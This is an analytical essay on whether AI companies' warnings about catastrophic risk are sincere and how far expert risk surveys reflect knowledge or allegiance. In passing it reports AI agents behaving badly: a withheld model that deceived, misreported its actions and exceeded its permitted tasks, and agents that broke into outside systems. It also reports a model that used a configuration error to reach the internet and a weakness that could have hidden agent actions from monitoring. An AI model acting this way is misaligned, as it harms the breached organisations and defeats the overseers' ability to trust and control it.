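People who can't tell whether a company believes its own warnings can look at what it gives up. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to any AI company, and holding back a new model costs $3 billion in sales. A company that privately considers the model safe would lose a net $2 billion by holding it back, so it will release the model. A company that expects the model to do $5 billion worth of harm, and cares about that harm, will hold it back, so observers can tell the two companies apart. If the delay cost only $500 million, both companies would hold the model back for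 the sake of their reputations, and observers couldn't tell which one believed its warnings.

The company must also have expected the cost and had no other good reason to accept it. A firm that withdraws a faulty product to avoid lawsuits loses money, but a firm with no concern for safety would do the same.

A sincere company can still be wrong. Suppose the reader is certain that the company warns only when it believes there is danger, but thinks its judgement is correct 70% of the time, for dangerous and harmless systems alike. A warning then raises the reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to about 11%. Acts against the company's own interests can show that its executives are afraid, but how much that fear should worry anyone else depends on how well the executives can judge the danger.

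### OpenAI's shelved model and its training pauses

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

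The timing made the decision more awkward for OpenAI. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, the company announced it a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have had an eager audience. But OpenAI still had new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said others would follow soon. The scrapped model would have been an upgrade to a flagship less than a month old.

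OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, and a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, particularly one designed to do complex tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so another incident could have been very expensive.

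OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is still some evidence of sincerity, because the company could have released it with a reassuring description and fixed the faults later. Whatever OpenAI's motives for disclosing them, the faults matter to anyone who worries about losing control of AI, because a model that hides its actions and ignores the limits of its authority is harder to supervise.

Withholding a model from customers does little to reduce risks inside the company. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for releasing a model to users. But the July attack came from agents in an internal test, and a company can keep testing and using a model it never sells.

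OpenAI's training pauses are more relevant to that danger. In August, Axios reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It stopped training its most capable models in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI didn't disclose this until 23 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

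The 11-day pause gave rivals time to catch up and may have left expensive computers idle. But it also helped OpenAI protect its own systems, and OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough to end it. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

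The company has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That may have been riskier for the company than the pause, since each notice could bring a complaint or a lawsuit, although the law may have required some of them. Together, these actions make it hard to believe that OpenAI's safety concerns are purely theatrical. But fear of more break-ins would explain them at least as well as fear of human extinction.

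### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In February 2026, however, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

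Even before February, anyone who took the pledge as strong proof of Anthropic's sincerity gave it too much weight. The pledge looked like a costly signal because keeping it could have been ruinously expensive, but Anthropic would pay nothing until the time came to keep it, and could rewrite it whenever it liked.

The company's beliefs are harder to infer from the removal. A company that had never taken the danger seriously would drop the pledge once it threatened sales. A company that believed Amodei's argument that stopping alone hands the lead to less careful rivals would also drop it. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have kept the pledge until someone tested it.

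The removal is clearer evidence about how careful Anthropic is than about how honest it is. It gives readers little reason to doubt that the company's leaders fear AI, but good reason to expect them to keep building it even when they are afraid. In the earlier table, this moves a reader who believes the company's warnings from 3.5% towards 14%.

Anthropic has grown very quickly. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. On 22 September, ten days after Amodei published his call to pace development, the company launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. He proposed that companies slow down together, so the launch doesn't by itself contradict his plan, but it does mean that Anthropic had not yet given up much for it. His commitment to admit outside evaluators could become a more convincing signal if they find something embarrassing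 and he lets them publish it.

### Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a small number of organisations because criminals might use its hacking abilities. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance the restricted release was like announcing a bomb and then offering its targets a shelter for $100 million. He suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in a few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

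Fast Company reports that OpenAI released a security tool soon afterwards and restricted access to it. This weakens Altman's charge of marketing fear, unless he thinks OpenAI was doing the same. But it doesn't refute the charge, because similar restrictions could mean either that both tools are dangerous or that both companies are using exclusivity to impress customers.

A company that restricts a product gives up sales, so the restriction is better evidence of concern than a warning alone. But restricting a product can also make it seem more valuable, and the chosen customers may pay a high price for it. The timing of wider access might later show which motive the company had. A company using scarcity as publicity would probably widen access once the attention faded, while a worried company would wait until potential victims had repaired the weaknesses that the tool could exploit. To tell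 the two apart, an outsider would need to know when the repairs were finished.

Altman's history makes him an unlikely person to dismiss talk of danger as salesmanship. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote in a blog post quoted by Platformer that "if humans are no longer the most-fit species, we may go away". He later compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. In September 2026, five months after he mocked Anthropic, he endorsed Amodei's proposal to slow down. He also competes with Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in persuading customers that its product is less remarkable than it sounds.

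### Sincere and profitable at once

A sunscreen manufacturer profits from warnings about skin cancer. Those warnings are true, and its managers may believe them, but the profit would give the manufacturer some reason to issue them even if the evidence were poor.

Suppose an AI company is both worried and eager for attention, so that it would warn with probability 0.95 if a system were dangerous and 0.6 if it weren't. Its warning would raise a reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to about 8%, compared with the 17% that a more disinterested company's warning could justify. The critics who describe extinction talk as hype are therefore right to give companies' warnings less weight. To justify giving them none, they must show that a company would be just as likely to warn about a harmless system as a dangerous one.

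Fear of AI and the ambition to profit from it may also have the same source. Amodei's belief in AI's power gives him reason both to fear it and to expect a fortune from building it.

Whether alarm is profitable depends on who hears it. It seems to be a poor way to mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act. Fast Company argues that constant warnings hurt AI companies' brands, and contrasts them with the launch of the iPhone, when Steve Jobs did not dwell on the harm it could do to attention spans. It cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

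Public hostility harms companies that need to keep growing. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more cash than they take in. They need more users, government contracts and permits for data centres to justify their valuations. Distrust also tends to bring stricter rules, as it did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. After the Fukushima accident, public opposition led Germany to close all its nuclear power stations.

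AI companies' warnings also reach investors and customers. Investors may hear a warning about world-changing power as a forecast of large returns, and a bank may hear a warning about hacking as a reason to buy protection. Altman's joke about the bomb shelter was about buyers like the bank. The same warning could lose a company support among some voters and gain it some customers, so an unpopular message may still be profitable.

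The public backlash doesn't prove that earlier warnings were sincere either, because the companies may not have expected it. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* quotes an Axios reporter who found executives at several leading AI companies surprised by the negative opinions. Accepting a backlash shows sincerity only if the speaker expected it. Warnings issued since the hostility became obvious are better evidence, and Amodei has continued to issue them. In 2026 he acknowledged that the public has a negative view of AI and called this "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He didn't think a publicity campaign could fix it, though he thought "actually curing cancer" might help.

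If the warnings were meant to win the public's trust, they have failed among younger Americans. *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports on a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34, in which about 75% did not trust Amodei to handle AI responsibly. The figure was about 70% for both Altman and Huang. Even Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the least distrusted of the nine executives, was distrusted by 65%. Amodei warns about AI the most, while Huang, who has spent the year attacking "doomers", complains the most about warnings. Because distrust of the two differed so little, respondents may have been judging technology executives as a class.

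The question was also about future responsibility, so a respondent who fully believed Amodei's warnings could easily have answered that they didn't trust him to handle the danger.

### Do people discount warnings by source?

When people reject a warning about extinction, they seldom volunteer the speaker's motives as the reason. Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the text of the 2023 statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It asked whether they agreed and why. Coders sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, and one explanation could count under several themes:

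- 36% said other problems were more important.
- 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction.
- 22% said AI wasn't a threat yet.
- About 9% said people would keep AI under control, and the same share mentioned its benefits.
- 5% said AI wasn't capable of such harm.
- 3% dismissed the fear as science fiction.

Suspicion that the signatories stood to gain wasn't among the recurring themes. If people rejected warnings mainly because they distrusted the source, that suspicion should have appeared often. However, the statement names no company, and respondents who didn't know that Altman and Amodei had signed it had no firm to suspect. Rethink Priorities also cautions that people may not know their real reasons, or may come up with reasons afterwards. A person whose first reaction was dislike of Silicon Valley might have written that climate change was more urgent.

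More recent discussions with voters did name the speakers. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of liberals and conservatives, who used a dial to record their reactions as they listened. In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which persuaded people much more.

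Conservatives may have discounted the executives' warnings, or they may have found the danger too hypothetical no matter who described it. The August script changed the evidence as well as the source. It also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising. Participants were not randomly assigned to a script, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing Musk, Altman and Amodei.

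Respondents were no more willing to accept the industry's good news. Engagious also tested a script with optimistic claims about AI, and many people didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy. At least some of the scepticism may be about large claims in general, including ones that make AI sound harmless.

Controlled experiments can keep the words the same and change only the speaker. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Participants read about either the environmental benefits or harms of AI, and the text came from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's expected effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

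The content of the text mattered far more than its source. Bad news lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. Good news raised it by 20 points from a scientist and 21 from a journalist. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the measured outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI, and with so many comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

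This is only indirect evidence about AI companies, because neither messenger had an obvious financial interest. The journalist was also reporting scientists' findings, so readers had little reason to treat the two differently. Readers might respond differently to a chief executive who owns shares in the company, and extinction is harder for them to picture than an electricity bill.

Experiments on extinction risk have usually changed the speaker and the argument together. *Paper Summary*, which describes research on American and Dutch residents, reports ten surveys of 50 people each. After seeing one media item, between 26% and 64% of participants showed greater awareness of AI as a threat to humanity, depending on the item. The items included a video of Musk, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning, and a Salon article on why society entrusts such a dangerous technology to technology executives.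 A difference between the Musk and Hawking results could come from the men's reputations, their arguments or the production of the videos. With 50 people per item, chance could also move a typical result by about 14 percentage points either way.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has a similar difficulty. The study randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading researcher and textbook author, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI. But Russell's text summarises the problem of controlling AI, while Aschenbrenner's describes a vivid near-future scenario, so any difference in the experts' reactions wouldn't show whether they cared who the author was.

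Research on chatbots gives better evidence that people can discount a biased source when someone points out the bias. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, some participants read a message about possible bias in language models before a short conversation with ChatGPT. The strongest message reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first received a general warning, and in one study others also learned that chatbot's particular motives.

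The second design could be adapted to AI companies. Two groups would read the same warning about catastrophe from the same company, and one of them, chosen at random, would also learn how much money the company could make if people believed it. A third group would read no warning. If people fully discounted the warning because of the money, those who knew about it would rate the risk no higher than the third group did. If they rated it lower, they would be treating the warning as evidence of safety, which cynicism alone doesn't justify.

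A message may also worry people more even if they find it less believable. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, participants read an article that appealed to fear, to hope or to both. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, even though its readers judged it less credible. The loss of credibility offset only part of the emotional effect. A company's alarming statement could therefore leave a listener both more suspicious of the company and more afraid of AI.

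Opinion polls fit this mixture better than wholesale rejection. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The Straits Times reports that 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Since 73% worried that the companies weren't doing enough to prevent harm, at least 28% of respondents must have had that worry and also favoured the slowdown the companies were asking for.

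They may agree with the companies without having taken their word for it. Some may have wanted a slowdown before any executive proposed one, and people who think the companies are reckless have an extra reason to want one. Similarly, Landymore presents the Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believe the AI leaders' warnings, but people who don't see those warnings as a marketing stunt may still have formed their view of the danger from films, news reports or dislike of the industry.

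## Whether expert ratings reflect knowledge or allegiance

An AI expert's estimate of catastrophic risk deserves more weight if it comes from knowing more about AI, and less if it comes from loyalty to an employer or a cause. The four main explanations for why experts differ from the public and from one another predict different errors.

Experts may rate the risk differently from the public because they know more. Their ratings would then be closer to the truth, whether higher or lower than the public's, and the best-informed experts should agree with one another more than other experts do.

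People may also choose careers based on their views of AI. Someone who fears AI may refuse to help build it, which would leave the field less worried than the public. But someone who thinks AI will matter more than any earlier technology, for good or ill, has a strong reason to join a leading company or a safety team. If people choose jobs this way, risk ratings should be low across most of the field and high in those few companies and teams.

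A job may then change what a person believes. Employees' pay, friendships and self-respect depend on their work, and few people like to think that their work endangers everyone. If so, employees should rate the risk as low and have high confidence in companies, particularly their own.

The differences may also come partly from the surveys, since each one reaches some parts of the field and misses others, which can bias the results in either direction. Safety researchers may be more eager than their colleagues to answer questions about danger, which would raise the average risk rating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may instead overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

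Two recent comparisons of experts with the public show that results can depend heavily on which experts are surveyed. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. On a similar question, Pew's figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public. Experts were more hopeful than the public in both surveys, but the two expert groups differed by 23 percentage points, the same gap as between practitioners and the public in the newer survey. Differences in wording and timing may explain some of the gap between the expert groups.

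### Safety knowledge and concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested whether knowledge explains experts' ratings, in a study that included an experiment with reading material. He emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 took part, about two-thirds of them academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with eight technical terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from safety research.

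The experts' beliefs formed two clusters. In one, AI is a controllable tool: future systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off if they misbehave, and catastrophic risks are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent: sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, so technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Not every expert fits neatly into one cluster. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

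People who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned. "Scalable oversight", for example, means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People more familiar with it tended to be less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

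Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so concern could equally have led to the familiarity. The terms also belong largely to a community organised around that fear. One of them, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Knowing the phrase suggests time spent among people who use it as well as knowledge. Nor does familiarity with a literature show that its conclusions are right. Astrologers know more about astrology than sceptics do, and that isn't evidence for astrology, though safety research has much better arguments.

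An expert can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents (51%) expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation, but only 21% were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the term that covers this idea. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others. So whether more knowledgeable experts are more or less concerned depends on which knowledge a survey tests.

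Field also compared people by the kind of work they do. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. AGI here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
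| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

If a company salary made people complacent, industry staff should be more complacent than academics on every question. They were somewhat more inclined to say the risks are overstated, but less inclined to trust that AI could be switched off or to consider safety work a waste of time. None of these differences is reliable, because the averages come from groups of only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry. With groups this small, a gap of 0.3 points between industry and academia could easily be due to chance.

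The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to dismiss in that way, but Field's recruitment makes it hard to generalise. Most of the people he contacted had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 of his own LinkedIn connections. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey and counted Field as a member, so their answers may reflect views within that programme more than those of safety researchers in general. He acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

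### Extinction in two large surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The organisation sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained in the analysis.

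Across three versions of a question, 1,489 respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 18.2% on average. About half (51%) put it at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The median on the most general version was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% is less dramatic than it sounds. People who guess at probabilities tend to choose round numbers, and only 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher, so the median would probably have stayed at 5% if a few more had answered 5%. The response rate also fell to 10%, from 15% in the 2023 round described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), so some of the change may be due to who replied.

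Researchers who wanted AI to slow down were not the only ones who rated its risk highly. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose a slower pace, 34% a faster pace and 29% the current pace. If the people who answered the questions about risk and pace were alike, at least a sixth of researchers put the chance of disaster at 10% or more without preferring a slower pace.

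University College London's survey gives a very different impression. Its team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. Karanam, who sorted most of the 3,718 answers by hand, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% mentioned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) came up more often.

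At most about one researcher in 19 criticized big technology firms (2.1% of answers) or development for profit (3.2%). Another 3.9% worried about a few dominant actors controlling AI. One respondent complained that the strongest teams belong to companies that pursue their own economic benefit rather than the well-being of all humans.

Karanam answers the question in her title with "our survey suggests not". That overstates the result, because unprompted answers don't show how likely people think a threat is. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 43% to 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals or AI that causes a catastrophe. Extinction isn't most researchers' chief worry in either survey.

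Neither survey found much difference between industry and academia. Karanam reports that about 3% of each group named existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods states that both groups gave a median of at least 5% in 2023. If working for a company strongly lowered people's ratings, the surveys should have found a gap, although two medians of "at least 5%" could still differ. "Industry" also includes people who build fraud detectors for banks, and they have much less at stake in the reputation of OpenAI or Anthropic than those companies' own staff do.

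### How much the respondents know

These ratings hold up poorly when the question changes, which is the best evidence on whether they rest on knowledge. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer in the latest survey was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, so although some delay is reasonable, 56 years is a lot. Portfolio notes that the researchers themselves aren't sure why the gap is so large.

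Thinking about the subject doesn't seem to change the typical rating much. In 2023, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the full sample. AI Impacts uses this as evidence that people already committed to worrying about AI didn't produce the result. It is good evidence of that, but it also counts against the idea that the 5% reflects special knowledge, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer. Educated people may write 5% when they think something is unlikely and have no way to calculate it.

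Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes a similar objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He doubts that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, and he would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, largely accepts that the numbers are rough. She replies in the *FAQ* that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that even guesses are enough to disprove this.

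### Who gets asked, and who replies

Dietterich was also among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If many sceptics did the same, the survey's risk estimates would be too high. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey, which would have the same effect.

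AI Impacts disputes the charge that worried people flooded its survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part, which should attract some who don't care about the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. These are strong replies, though they can't account for everyone who didn't respond. In the latest round, about 760 respondents gave a 10% or greater chance of disaster, which is less than 4% of the addresses on the list. The claim that half the field agrees with them depends on the 90% who didn't respond holding similar views.

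Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey's list of venues left out FAccT and AIES, which she described as the top venues for AI and ethics. People who publish there are more likely to study discrimination, privacy and labour, and some share Timnit Gebru's view that talk of extinction distracts from such harms. Omitting them probably raises the survey's estimate of extinction risk. If the survey had asked about trust in companies, omitting them would probably have made researchers look more trusting than they are.

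Grace and her colleagues point out that they expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023 and got similar answers about extinction. The result therefore doesn't depend on two particular conferences, but the added venues were also technical, so the expansion didn't test Mitchell's point. Nobody has the data to determine how much leaving out ethics venues matters. If authors from those venues made up a tenth of an enlarged sample, and only 20% of them gave a 10% or greater chance of disaster, the share of all respondents who did so would fall from 51% to about 48%. The median would then drop below 10%, but almost half the sample would still see a substantial risk.

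Some critics also suspect the organisers of bias. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the *FAQ* she adds that much of the money goes to paying respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias she was trying to create. The funders may still have affected which questions the survey asks, even if they did not affect the answers.

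AI Impacts has its own criticisms of the London survey, which got a 4% response rate and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is judging a competitor, but such a low response rate does leave more room for bias. A smaller survey gives some indication of opinion after the events of summer 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. That is close to the AI Impacts result, though the outcome and the sample were different.

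These surveys have the worst coverage of the companies whose staff have the most to gain. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading firms, because those firms publish less and less at the venues it uses to find respondents. A survey of published researchers can therefore find no difference between industry and academia while missing the people most likely to show one.

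### Employees who give high ratings

Several of these people emphasize the danger, although simple financial interest would lead them to play it down. Evan Hubinger, for example, put the risk at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving put the risk at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

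The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed Irving and 11 other current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that another interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. These cases show that a company salary doesn't force people to give low ratings, but they can't be used to judge what the average employee thinks. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

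Safety staff also have interests that could affect their ratings. An alignment researcher's job matters more if AI is dangerous, so loyalty to that work could raise a risk rating. Loyalty to the product could lower it, since a company's sales team benefits if customers think AI is harmless. Sceptics suspect that alarm also serves the company as a whole, and Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* connects this suspicion with the share offerings likely at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewer that listeners should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

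Researchers should be suspicious when an AI company's employee rates the risk of advanced AI, but suspicion alone doesn't tell them which way to correct the rating. If they take a low rating as proof that the employee is protecting the product and a high one as proof that the employee is advertising it, they can attribute any rating to self-interest but can't use self-interest to predict one. A better test would check whether employees favour their own firm. An employee could sincerely believe that AI is very dangerous and still judge their employer too kindly, especially if they accept the argument that a careful company must stay in the race. Researchers could ask staff at each leading firm how likely every firm, including their own, is to lose control of a model. If Anthropic's staff rated Anthropic safest while OpenAI's staff rated OpenAI safest, at least one group would be wrong, and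 allegiance would be the first explanation to consider.

### Following people from job to job

Even if a survey found that company staff worried less than academics, it couldn't show whether companies attract less worried people or whether working at one reduces worry. Suppose 200 researchers have just finished their doctorates, and half of them are worried about extinction. In one scenario, 30 worried and 70 unworried people join companies, the rest stay at universities, and nobody changes their mind. In another, companies and universities each get 50 worried and 50 unworried people. Then 20 of the worried people at companies stop worrying, and 20 of the unworried people at universities start. Both scenarios end with 30% worried at companies and 70% at universities, so a single survey at the end couldn't distinguish between them.

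Departures also make expert ratings harder to interpret, because worry can lead people to leave a company or to stay. Alex Turner, who thinks many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, left Google DeepMind in June 2026. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left the same company after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Nanda has stayed, but SMARTmania reports that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk. If most worried employees left, as Turner did, the remaining staff would be less worried on average even if nobody changed their mind. If most stayed, as Nanda has, the staff would become more worried on average, which could explain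 Samuel Marks's remark that more senior staff at Anthropic are more concerned.

Interviewing the same people before and after they change jobs would show whether working at a company makes people calmer about AI or calmer people choose to work there. If selection is responsible, those who join companies will already be calmer than their classmates before they apply, whereas an effect of the job would appear only after they start. The fairest comparison would be between people who received offers from the same company, some of whom had to decline for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city. Otherwise, people might switch jobs because their views were already changing, and researchers could mistake that change for an effect of the job.

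Even a clear change in an expert's ratings after joining a company wouldn't prove allegiance. New employees at leading companies get larger salaries, but they also see unreleased models and failed safety tests, so the change might reflect knowledge. Ratings made after the person leaves could help distinguish the two, because someone who leaves keeps what they have learned but no longer has a manager to please or a team to defend. A return to the old rating within a year or so would suggest allegiance, while a rating that stayed at its new level would suggest knowledge.

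The interviews would have to be confidential at every stage, because people who leave a company also become freer to speak. Researchers would need to record shares as well as salaries, since a former employee such as Coxon can still hold a stake in a company he criticises.

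## Whether incidents and arguments change minds

If people's existing attitudes toward AI companies and technology determined how risky they think AI is, new evidence would hardly change their views, or would push trusting and distrustful people further apart. The events of 2026 and experiments that present people with arguments both test this.

During the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, and OpenAI later traced the attack to its own agents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported another case at Anthropic in early September, and later that month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's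 agents had probed US government websites. Both companies paused some of their work in response.

### Polls before and after the disclosures

Comparing answers to the same question before and after the disclosures gives a rough idea of their effect. The change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll. If each poll has a margin of three points, the margin for the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so a smaller change could easily be due to chance.

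Quinnipiac's polls are the most useful here because one preceded the disclosures and one followed them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 53%. In both months, 34% expected more good than harm.

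The Straits Times reports that 39% of Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since pollsters began asking in March. But the rise is within the margin of error for a change between polls. The August poll also came after the July disclosures, so the comparison is less a test of their effect than of September's events, including Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call to slow down.

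Pew's longer series shows a large rise in concern about AI, but the incidents can't have caused it, because Pew finished its latest interviews on 28 June, before any of them were disclosed. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 37% in 2021. Nearly all the increase came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. Roser notes that the 2021 question also described AI slightly differently.

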